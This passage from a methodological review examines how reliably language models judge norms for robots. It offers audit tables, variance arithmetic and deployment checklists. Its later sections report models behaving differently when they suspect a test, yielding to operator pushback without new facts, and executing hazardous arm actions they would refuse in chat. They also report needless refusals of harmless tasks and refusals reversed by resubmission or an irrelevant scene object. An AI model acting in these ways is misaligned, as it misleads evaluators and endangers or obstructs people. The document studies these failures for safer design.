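| Role | Not reported | Someone living with a family | Predictor of US ratings; system prompt not reported | Predictor of agreement; system prompt not reported |
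| Option order | Not reported | No options | 0 to 9 only | Lowest share first only |
| Temperature | Not reported | 0.9 | 0.25 or 0.5; GPT-5 had no such setting | 0 |
| Runs per item | 1 | 3 | 5 | Not reported |
| Model version | Names and dates only | Given for 4 of 5 models | Dated for 3 of 4 models | Given for 10 of 11 models |

### What the audit shows about each result

GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority in only two cases in the robot study. In both, it recommended that the robot deliberately lose after a child made a poor move. Narrow majorities of people opposed this, 54% when the child was calm and 52% when the child was frustrated. If all 82 people answered, the votes were 44 to 38 and 43 to 39, so GPT-4 would have matched the majority in every case had four people changed their minds in the first and three in the second. The evidence for GPT-4's own judgments is just as weak,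 because Rogers and colleagues asked each question once. Their broader finding, that most of the models opposed letting people win while people were more willing to allow it, is better supported because it comes from several models and cases.

Refusals also affect the comparison. Claude declined every question about the swimming lesson, and Cohere's model, Coral, declined every question. Each question was run only once, so it is unclear whether Claude always refuses such questions or happened to refuse in that run.

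Abbo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and two other models performed on par with people. The "people" were three respondents, aged 21, 35 and 67, who each supplied a third of the human answers. A different three could easily have scored higher or lower than 7.67. The raters also judged how much they agreed with a reply, so they may have rewarded fuller writing. When a guest asks about the family's finances, GPT-4 would "politely decline" because the matter is private, while one of the respondents would say "I don't know". (The paper dates its evaluation to June 2023, a month before Meta released LLaMA-2, so the date or the model name may be wrong.)

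The prompt in that study starts with "You live in a home with a family," which makes the results hard to apply to a household robot. GPT-4's response to catching the teenage son smoking was to confront him and explain the consequences of breaking the rules. Raters may well accept that from a relative but object to it from a robot.

In the study of everyday norms, GPT-4.5 came closer to the average human rating than any of the 555 participants did. But the model was asked to predict the average, while the participants gave their own opinions, so a participant with a sincere but unusual opinion was counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of what society thinks, which is probably partly true. Asking people to predict the average too would show how much of GPT-4.5's lead comes from the difference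 in tasks.

Galarnyk and colleagues are the only ones of the four to vary the wording. All three of their prompts offer the same five answers, from "less than 1%" to "more than 90%". One prompt adds a description to each answer, and another refers the model to a table of descriptions. The score is the average number of steps between the model's answer and the most common human answer, so lower is better. These are averages over the paper's four sets of rules:

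| | Answers only | With descriptions | With a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Arctic | 0.85 | 1.43 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.79 | 2.46 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The best-scoring model differs from prompt to prompt. Llama-3.1 8B falls from second place among the eleven models to last, while GPT-4o hardly changes. Llama's score of 2.46 is worse than it would get by always choosing the middle answer, which could never be more than 2 steps off.

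The descriptions do add some meaning. None of the five answers fits an estimate that 60% of people would agree, for example, and the description of "50%" as a controversial belief may help a model choose. The comparison therefore measures the effect of clarification as well as rewording. Still, a reader who saw only one of the three columns would misjudge how firm the study's ranking of the models is.

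The scoring of refusals also affects the figure, because the team gave every refusal the maximum distance of 4 steps. Llama-3.1 8B refused 20 of the 400 rules under the plainest prompt, and those refusals account for 0.20 of its average distance of 0.79 steps.

### When the correlation stays and the decision changes

Suppose a model rates how strongly a robot should announce its next action in four situations, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the robot speaks if the rating is at least 3.5. A small change to the prompt then raises every rating by 0.5.

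| Situation | Old rating | Robot speaks | New rating | Robot speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | no | 2.7 | no |
| B | 3.1 | no | 3.6 | yes |
| C | 3.6 | yes | 4.1 | yes |
| D | 4.4 | yes | 4.9 | yes |

The ranking is the same, so the rank correlation with human ratings is too. The Pearson correlation also stays the same, because adding a constant doesn't affect it. But the robot now speaks in three situations instead of two. A shift of 0.5 is small compared with the 1.8 points by which GPT-4 overrated two kinds of robot communication in the reruns by Wachowiak and colleagues.

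Correlation and error also rank the models differently in the study of everyday norms. GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variance in human ratings than GPT-4.5 did, but its mean absolute error was larger, at 0.81 against 0.68. Strimling and colleagues suggest that ranking norms and rating them accurately may rely on different computational mechanisms. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 uses the scale differently, for instance by rating everything a little higher. Anyone could test this with the published data by fitting a line from GPT-5's ratings to the human ones on half of the scenarios and measuring the error on the other half. If GPT-5's error falls below GPT-4.5's when both are corrected this way, its use of the scale explains its larger original error.

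No such correction helps with large errors on individual items, which can occur even when the overall correlation is high. People rated reading in class 7.89 out of 9 for appropriateness, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it about 2.15. A classroom robot that used the model's ratings and objected to anything below 4.5 would object to a student reading. Asking a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the models' errors correlated with one another at 0.29 to 0.60.

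For a robot, the more useful figure is the share of situations in which the model's and people's ratings fall on the same side of the threshold, with separate counts for acting when people wouldn't want it and failing to act when they would. The researcher has to set the threshold before looking at the results, since moving it can improve the figure. The researcher should also list separately the situations close to the threshold, such as Situation C, which would switch from "speak" to "stay silent" if its old rating dropped by only 0.2.

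### How to divide 100 calls

Return to the question of whether a delivery robot may drive between two visitors who are talking, and suppose the researcher can afford 100 calls. Averaged over all reasonable prompt forms, the model says yes with probability $p = 0.7$. The probability differs between forms, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_f = 0.15$. If the researcher uses $J$ forms and runs each one $R$ times, the standard error of the overall yes rate is

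$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{J} + \frac{p(1-p)}{JR}}$$

The term with $\sigma_f^2$ reflects the luck of which forms the researcher happened to write, and only more forms can reduce it. The other term reflects random variation between runs. (Strictly, its numerator should be $p(1-p) - \sigma_f^2$, but this lowers the results below by less than 0.003.)

| Forms | Runs per form | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
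| 1 | 100 | 0.157 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.116 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.048 |

Running one prompt form 100 times gives a standard error of about 0.16, and a million runs would only reduce it to 0.15. Running ten forms ten times each also takes 100 calls but gives a standard error of about 0.07.

By the formula, 100 forms with one run each are best. But someone has to write those forms and check that they all mean the same thing, and one run can't show whether a form always produces a "no" or did so by chance. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests models as graders of other models' output, found one that gave inconsistent answers to more than a fifth of prompts when they were repeated word for word. Repeating each form a few times separates this noise from the effect of wording. Few repetitions may be enough, as *Introducing HALC* (2025) concluded after running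 100 prompt variants 50 times each, though on two Mistral models that were sorting comments into categories.

The researcher doesn't know the 0.15 in advance, but can estimate it from the data. Say the ten forms produce these yes rates over ten runs each (the numbers are invented):

0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0

The ten rates have a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.042. Part of that variance is run-to-run noise, which can be estimated by averaging $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(R-1)$ over the forms. This gives 0.019. The remaining 0.023 is the variance between forms, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15.

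The standard error is the standard deviation of the ten rates, 0.205, divided by $\sqrt{10}$, which gives 0.065. With so few forms, the 95% range is about 0.55 to 0.85. Treating the 100 answers as independent would give 0.61 to 0.79, which is too narrow because answers to the same form resemble one another.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this matters on programming tasks, with problems in place of prompt forms. Pooling all the runs made the ranges about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. Rerunning the same problems without limit could have narrowed the correct range by only 14% for a typical model. The same formula applies to robot norms, but these figures won't carry over, because a model usually gets the same result every time it runs a programming problem.

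A researcher who used only one form can't estimate the spread between forms, however many runs there are. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) uses the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for generalising from one wording as if other wordings would make no difference, and points out that the resulting margin of error is only a lower bound. Three of the four audited studies used only one form. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, handles this limitation well by giving a range for the choice of its 225 vignettes and stating that it did not try other phrasings.

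For a whole survey rather than a single question, the researcher should compute the agreement figure separately for each form and report the average and the range. The researcher can also average the model's answers over the forms before correlating them with people's, but this usually gives a higher correlation because some of the noise cancels, so the report has to state which method it used. The figure also depends on which situations the survey includes. To account for this, the researcher can resample whole situations, keeping all the forms and runs of each one together.

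### Three claims that go by "reproducible"

A paper that calls its result reproducible could mean any of these:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The same outputs can be reproduced | Send the same prompts to the same model and compare the answers one by one |
| The same figure returns on a rerun | Collect new answers and recompute the agreement figure |
| The figure holds across reasonable prompts | Change the wording, order or layout and recompute it |

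Evidence for one claim may not establish the others. A model running on fixed hardware and software can return identical text each time and still give the opposite verdict after a paraphrase. Many individual answers can also differ between two reruns while the correlation barely changes.

Galarnyk and colleagues set the temperature to 0 "for reproducibility". This makes the outputs easier to reproduce, though it doesn't guarantee the same outputs on a hosted model, but their results show that the ranking of the models depends on the prompt. Strimling and colleagues queried each model five times per scenario, so a rerun is more likely to return a similar figure. Nobody can check this for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI retired it a few months after the team collected its answers.

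*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that the most meaningful replication is for independent teams to run the same specification on other model families or later versions. This is also the practical test for robot builders, since they will use a newer model than the original study did. But a different figure on a newer model doesn't show that the original was wrong.

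### One prompt fixed in advance, or many

A researcher may be able to raise an agreement figure by choosing a favourable prompt, model or settings. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated a well-known study in which GPT-3 predicted American voters' answers to one survey question from their answers to the others. In the original study, the simulated answers reproduced the relationships between the survey questions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 between the human and simulated patterns. Cummins used 66 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, prompt layout and amount of background information, each of which a researcher could defend. In the 53 that produced enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Some of this range comes from the models, so changing only the prompt would probably produce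 a smaller one.

His other experiment tested how well each of 252 combinations recovered the correlation between two attitude scales in a smaller sample of 85 people. He repeatedly split the people into halves and checked whether the simulated answers came closer to one half than the other half did. On average, 45% of the combinations did, but at least one did in 99.7% of the splits, so someone who tries enough combinations will almost always find one that seems to do better than real people.

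Preregistering one prompt, which means publishing it in a plan before collecting data, removes this opportunity and lets the researcher keep the survey's own wording. But the prompt is still a single draw from the possible forms, so preregistration doesn't make the figure more precise. In the corridor example, the standard error stays at 0.16.

Averaging over many forms deals with the precision problem but has others. The participants usually saw one form, so the average compares the model's answers to ten questions with people's answers to one. A researcher can still choose a set of forms that makes the agreement look better. Some forms also don't belong in the set. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the variants to keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring the same, which excludes a form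 that swaps "should" for "must".

The two approaches work well together. Before collecting answers, the researcher names one main form, normally the survey's wording, and a fixed set of variants. The report then gives the agreement figure for the main form and the average and range over the set. If the main form's figure is much higher than the average, readers know not to expect the same agreement from their own wording. A robot builder still needs the figure for the exact prompt the robot will send.

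A researcher may have a good reason to tune the prompt to the human data, such as forecasting later surveys. In that case, Cummins recommends using one part of the human data to choose the prompt and reporting the agreement on the rest. The parts have to be large enough. With his 85 people, the best combination missed the human correlation by 0.003 on the half he used to select it and by 0.381 on the other half. With 500 people in the voter study, the best combination's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

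### A reporting checklist

Behavioural scientists published a general checklist, *GUIDE-LLM*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026. Researchers who follow it report the exact model version, the date of access, the settings, the number of runs, the full prompts and system instructions, and any changes they made to the prompts after seeing interim results. It doesn't require them to test a second wording or reverse the options, so they could complete every item and still report a figure that depends on one phrasing. The list below covers what a reader needs to judge an agreement figure for robot norms.

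1. Actor and norm question. State whether the prompt describes a robot, a person or the model itself, and print the question with its deontic term.
2. Human data. Give the number of people, their country, the date and the exact question they answered. For each situation, report how the answers split, so that readers can spot majorities of 52%.
3. Prompt forms. Print every form in full, including the ones that gave poor agreement, and describe how readers checked that the forms describe the same facts.
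4. Role. Quote the system prompt, or state that there was none.
5. Answer format. List the options or scale labels in the order the model saw them, and say whether the study balanced the order and labels.
6. Sampling. Report the temperature or reasoning effort, the number of runs per form, and whether each run was a separate call.
7. Model. Give the provider, the snapshot name, the route (API, app or own hardware) and the first and last day of data collection.
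8. Refusals and unusable answers. Count them for each form and explain how they entered the score. If they make up more than a few percent, give the figure with and without them.
9. Agreement. Report a rank correlation, the mean error with its sign, and the share of situations on the same side of a threshold set in advance. Give each one for the main form and as an average and range over all the forms.
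10. Uncertainty. Calculate the standard error from the differences between forms and between situations, not from the total number of calls.
11. Order of decisions. State which choices the researchers made before they saw the human data and which they made afterwards.
12. Files. Publish the raw outputs, the code and the human answers.

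## Robots that query a model while they act

When a robot queries a model during its work, software writes the prompts, and nobody reads the answers before the robot acts on them. The robot also faces the same situation many times, so if the model's answer varies between queries, the robot treats people differently from one day to the next.

### Where the verdict enters the control loop

A robot's control loop is the cycle in which it senses its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts. Builders can use a norm verdict in this loop to choose an action, veto an action that another program chose, or explain a refusal.

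Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, describe Rosie, a childcare robot that queries a language model before acting. When a child under three asks for a large pair of scissors, Rosie checks with the model whether fetching them would violate a norm. The model identifies two violations, so Rosie queries it again for an alternative that would still satisfy the child, and it returns safety scissors and the mother's consent. Rosie then stores the new norms so it can handle familiar requests quickly from memory and use the slower model only for unfamiliar ones. The paper presents this as a vision and reports no working robot.

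*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a "safety brain", a separate module that can veto an instruction before it reaches the robot's body. The module checks each instruction against a constitution, which is a list of rules in ordinary language included in the model's prompt. The researchers didn't build the whole system, but they tested the check on seven harmful driving commands, such as hitting a pedestrian. Without a constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught five of the seven. It caught six when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and all seven when the prompt added a reminder that the situation was real. The test included only harmful commands, so it doesn't measure how often the check would block safe ones.

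How often the robot asks also matters. If the module blocks driving between the two visitors in 90% of checks, and the planning software resubmits the same plan after every refusal, the module will approve it within five attempts 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$). The robot should therefore keep the first verdict until the situation changes. Frequent checks can also stop harmless work. If each check wrongly blocks a harmless action 2% of the time, a task with 30 checks will fail 45% of the time.

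In *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024) gave GPT-4 eight scenes in which someone gives a robot an improper command, such as a student asking a robot teacher for an exam answer. For each scene, GPT-4 ranked five replies, one that obeyed the command and four that refused it. It ranked the obedient reply last in seven scenes and fourth in the other.

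GPT-4's reasons for refusing often differed from people's. Of 100 participants, 64 thought the robot should mention a different kind of information than GPT-4's top reply did. GPT-4 nearly always mentioned the robot's role ("a good teacher will not give their students answers"), while people who wrote their own refusals mostly mentioned the circumstances, such as the exam in progress. This difference may not matter much, since 80 participants rated GPT-4's reply as appropriate. A bigger limitation is that none of the scenes contained a proper command, so the study did not test whether GPT-4 would refuse those too.

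### Prompts assembled from perception

In an experiment, a person writes the scene description, such as "Two visitors are standing in the corridor, talking." A robot has to generate that description from camera images and other sensor data, and use speech recognition to transcribe a nurse's order. Software then inserts the results into a template, such as "A delivery robot is carrying LOAD to DESTINATION. Ahead of it: SCENE. May the robot ACTION?"

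If a robot passes the same visitors three times, its image-captioning program might describe them as "two people talking", "two people blocking the corridor" and "two people standing apart". The loaded word "blocking" then enters the prompt without anyone having chosen it. Setting the language model's temperature to 0 doesn't remove this variation, because the model receives a different prompt each time.

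*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which following an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one task, the robot is told to pick up a mug that is only a picture on a monitor, and trying to grasp it damages the screen. The robot's text log described the mug as "on the screen", which most models took to mean a mug standing on the monitor. Six models carried out the harmful action in 50 of 60 episodes with the log and in 30 of 60 with camera images.

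Text was safer than camera images in a task about lighting a candle under a cotton curtain. The text log included the curtain's height above the wick, which is hard to judge from a photograph. The models lit the candle in 14 of 60 episodes with text and 30 of 60 with images. Builders therefore can't rely on one kind of input to be safer in every task.

An irrelevant object can also change the result. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) took 846 instructions that a robot-planning model with a constitution had refused, and used an image editor to add one everyday object to the scene. The added object reversed the refusal 5.68% of the time, while asking again with the original image reversed it 0.24% of the time. Testing the planner by repeating identical queries would therefore have greatly overestimated its stability.

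Lin and colleagues generated 20 candidate objects per task, and at least one object reversed the refusal in 20.2% of the tasks. If all 20 counted and the reversals had been spread evenly, about two thirds of the tasks would have had at least one. The reversals are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, mostly those in which neither the instruction nor the scene looks dangerous on its own.

Builders can reduce the variation by having the perception software choose descriptions from a fixed list, round distances, and report objects in a fixed order. But the software then can't describe anything that isn't on the list. If the list contains "talking" but not "crying", the model can't take a visitor's distress into account. An "other" entry that makes the robot call a member of staff would catch some of these cases.

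### When the action doesn't follow the verdict

A model that gives the right verdict in text may still take the wrong action when it controls a robot. Alt presented each task in six formats with the same information, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. Only the three open-weight models showed this rise, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 2% to 80%. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model's output had mentioned the hazard before the model acted.

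Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, found a similar gap in closed models. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused 73% of harmful requests in text but 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the gripper's position. In simulation, identifying the objects for the models made almost no difference.

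Both studies tested two of the same OpenAI models, so the choice of models can't fully explain why Alt found no rise in closed models. The tasks and methods of control also differed, and Sun and colleagues used only five tasks with one wording each. Either result could depend on the choice of tasks.

One way to narrow the gap is to ask for the norm verdict in a separate text query and have ordinary software enforce it. The model that moves the arm then can't override a verdict of "forbidden". This works only if the separate query contains the facts that make the action wrong.

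### Five encounters in the same corridor

Suppose the model says that the delivery robot may drive between two talking visitors with probability $p$, and the robot meets such visitors $n$ times. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that it treats all the encounters alike is

$$P(\text{all alike}) = p^n + (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.6$ and five encounters, this is $0.078 + 0.010$, or about 9%.

| Probability of the more common verdict | 2 encounters | 5 encounters | 20 encounters |
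|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 82% |

If a robot encounters talking visitors every day, a model that gives the same verdict nine times out of ten will probably give conflicting verdicts within a week. For the robot to treat five encounters alike 95% of the time, the model has to give the same verdict in about 99% of queries. Visitors can't tell whether the variation comes from random sampling or from different scene descriptions. Encounters that share a description will agree more often than the table suggests.

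People may notice this inconsistency more than a constant error. If the robot always waits for visitors to move, staff can learn to expect it, allow an extra minute for deliveries, and report the problem to the builder, who can reproduce it. But people won't know whether to step aside for a robot that waits one day and pushes through the next. A visitor who sees it wait for a doctor and then drive between two patients may also suspect favouritism, even though the difference is due to chance.

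Inconsistency also makes it harder to regain trust. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Atuhurra, 2024) lists apologies, explanations and promises among the ways a robot can repair trust after an error. But a robot that drives between visitors in 60% of encounters and promises not to do it again has a 60% chance of breaking its promise the next time. No one seems to have tested whether people mind inconsistency more than constant error, and constant error is clearly worse if it hurts someone every time.

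### Five designs

| Design | Consistency | Delay | Cost | Fit to new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed, tested template | Wording is stable; scene descriptions and sampling still vary | One call | One call per decision | Good, if the template has room for the relevant facts |
| Five prompt forms and a vote | Less dependent on any one form; contested cases still vary | The slowest of five parallel calls | Five calls | Good |
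| Five forms, and a person if they disagree | High, if the robot stores the person's answer | Seconds to minutes when it asks | Five calls and staff time | Very good while someone is available |
| Norms compiled and reviewed beforehand | Highest | Almost none | Staff time for writing and revising | Poor without a safe default |
| Model stored on the robot | No unannounced updates; answers still depend on the input | No network delay, but slower hardware | Hardware and testing | Often weaker than with a large model |

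Taking a majority vote does little to make a robot consistent on a contested norm. If the model gives its more common answer with probability $p = 0.6$, taking the majority of five answers raises the chance that the robot treats five encounters alike only from 9% to 15%. Voting is more useful against a bias that affects some of the prompt forms, such as a preference for the first option.

The robot can treat disagreement among the five forms as a warning and ask a person. If it acts alone only when all five agree, it will ask in 91% of encounters at $p = 0.6$, 41% at 0.9 and 5% at 0.99. At $p = 0.6$, it acts on the less common verdict without asking in 1% of encounters. These figures assume independent answers, but forms that all contain the same mistaken scene description may well agree on the wrong verdict.

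Frequent questions would annoy the staff, so the robot should remember the answers. Ayub and Wagner (2020) built part of such a system on Pepper, a humanoid robot, in *What am I allowed to do here?*. At each of ten places on a university campus, Pepper asked at most three yes/no questions about what it was allowed to do, and stored each norm with an interval on a scale from 0 (not permitted) to 1 (permitted). Quiet talking in a library ended up at 0 to 0.5, so the answers evidently differed. Pepper must recognise a place before it can apply the right norms, and it did so in only 80% of cases. Ayub and Wagner didn't test whether the robot acted well on what it had learned.

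The robot should also let only named members of staff override a refusal. In Alt's experiment, an operator pushed back whenever a model declined a hazardous task. Models gave way in 22% of these cases when they controlled the robot and in 10% in chat, usually after a reassurance that contained no new facts. Alt suggests requiring anyone who overrides a refusal to acknowledge the specific hazard.

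Running the model on the robot avoids network failures, but the model usually has to be small. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which tests models' understanding of physical safety, found that small models and those with less computing time typically did worse. The builder will often also have to use an open-weight model, the kind whose unsafe actions increased so much in SayDo.

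In *HazardArena* (2026), additional training of a robot's control model to refuse unsafe actions reduced the rate at which a real arm completed them from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe instructions stayed about the same. According to the paper, a low completion rate alone doesn't prove refusal, because a robot can also attempt an action and fail to finish it.

A robot that queries a model over a network needs the model's judgment before it reaches the people concerned. At one metre per second, it travels three metres during a three-second query. It should therefore send the query early or slow down, and its collision avoidance must never wait for a language model.

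### Live queries or compiled norms

The best reason for live queries is that nobody can write down every norm in advance. Malle and colleagues found that hardly any norms apply to more than one scene. A general rule can also fail because of one detail. Emptying leftovers into the waste beaker is routine in a laboratory, but in one SayDo task the leftover is bleach and the beaker contains acid, so mixing them releases chlorine gas. A rule that permits emptying leftovers would allow this. The six models, which could read the sample records, mixed the two in only 15 of 360 episodes. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that checks a robot's actions while the robot works, and it also criticises earlier guards because people can easily bypass their static rules.

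The argument for compiled norms is that people can read them, object to them and correct them before the robot acts. The robot treats the same situation the same way each time, if it recognises it, and a model provider's update can't change the rules. Models are also much better at applying listed norms than at guessing which ones people follow, as GPT-4.1's results on SNIC show. A model can still help to write the norms. Sermanet and colleagues generated rules from images of homes and offices, and insist that people review every constitution before use.

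A constitution in a prompt settles only part of a robot's behavior in advance, because the model still has to interpret the rules each time. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. The wording of the rules also affects how often the model agrees with human labels. With one generated list of 32 rules, agreement was 79.1%, lower than the 83.6% without any rules (although the model answered a slightly different question when it had no rules). After five rounds of automatic amendments, agreement rose to 86.7%. The best list reached 87.7%, but it was almost nine times as long as the amended one, which adds delay and makes human review impractical.

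The choice between compiled norms and live judgment depends largely on what happens when no rule fits. In the corridor, waiting and asking only takes a minute, so compiled norms with "wait and ask" as the default are better. If a patient has collapsed and no staff are nearby, waiting may do harm, and a fallible live judgment may be better than none.

For most robots, it makes sense to combine compiled norms for frequent situations with a live query that checks for unusual facts. The query may change "permitted" to "ask a person", but never "forbidden" to "permitted". This makes the robot more likely to stop unnecessarily. When controlling the arm, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20% of SayDo's harmless tasks unfinished and GPT-6 Astra left 28%, partly because of simulator failures.

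Staff should review new verdicts before the robot stores them. Rosie would store norms directly from the model, which makes a single robot consistent but may preserve a chance answer. If ten robots each asked the model once about a norm with $p = 0.6$, all ten would store the same verdict only 0.6% of the time.

### An acceptance test

The robot's builder should run this test before deployment and again after every change to the model, the prompt or the perception software.

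1. Record the exact configuration, including the model snapshot, reasoning effort, system prompt, template and compiled norms.
2. Collect situations from the robot's actual workplace. Have staff classify each action as required, recommended, permitted or forbidden before they see the model's answers, and mark the cases on which they disagree.
3. Pair each forbidden action with a harmless version of the same scene, and add a version with an acceptable alternative. For the corridor, the harmless version could have two empty chairs in place of the visitors, and the alternative could be a clear path around them.
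4. Vary what the robot perceives without changing the relevant facts. Move the camera, change the lighting, put a mug on the windowsill and use different log phrases.
5. Run the complete control loop several times for each version. Most runs can take place in simulation, since refusal rates in the study by Sun and colleagues were similar there (19%) and on the real robot (18%), but some should use the physical robot.
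6. When the robot refuses, have an operator push back with a fixed script.
7. Compare the results with limits set in advance.

These limits are examples for the delivery robot:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Forbidden actions that could hurt someone | 0 in 300 runs |
| Same verdict across variations of a settled case | at least 99% |
| Harmless tasks completed | at least 95% |
| Encounters in which the robot asks a person | at most 5% |
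| Queries answered within two seconds | at least 99% |

The 300 runs have to cover many situations, because repeating one scene tests only that scene. Even with zero failures in 300 runs, the true failure rate could be about 1%, which is far too high when a failure could seriously injure someone. Limits on speed and force therefore have to protect people regardless of the model's judgment.

Retesting after a model update is practical. With *Inspect Robots* (2026), a software framework for robot evaluations, each additional model took 3 to 8 hours to test on a small set of tasks, with 20 trials each. Between full tests, a fixed set of text queries can show whether the model has changed.

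The builder should compare individual cases, as well as totals, with the previous test. When Alt ran one model through two versions of the control software, both produced almost the same number of unsafe episodes, 27 and 28 in text and 38 and 35 in the simulator. But over a larger set of episodes, 23 were unsafe only with one version and 29 only with the other.

### What to log

A test can make a model look safer than it is. In SayDo, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The builder therefore also needs records from normal operation. For each query, the robot should log:

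- the sensor data and the scene description that the software made from them;
- the full prompt, the settings and the model name that the API returned;
- the raw answer, the verdict, the delay and any retries;
- the action the robot took, and whether a physical safety system stopped it;
- any question to a person, with the answer and the role of whoever gave it;
- the versions of the template, the perception software and the compiled norms.

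Hospital images may show patients, so the robot should delete them after a short period and keep only descriptions that don't identify anyone. Staff can then search the log for encounters with the same relevant facts but different verdicts, and add those cases to the next acceptance test.
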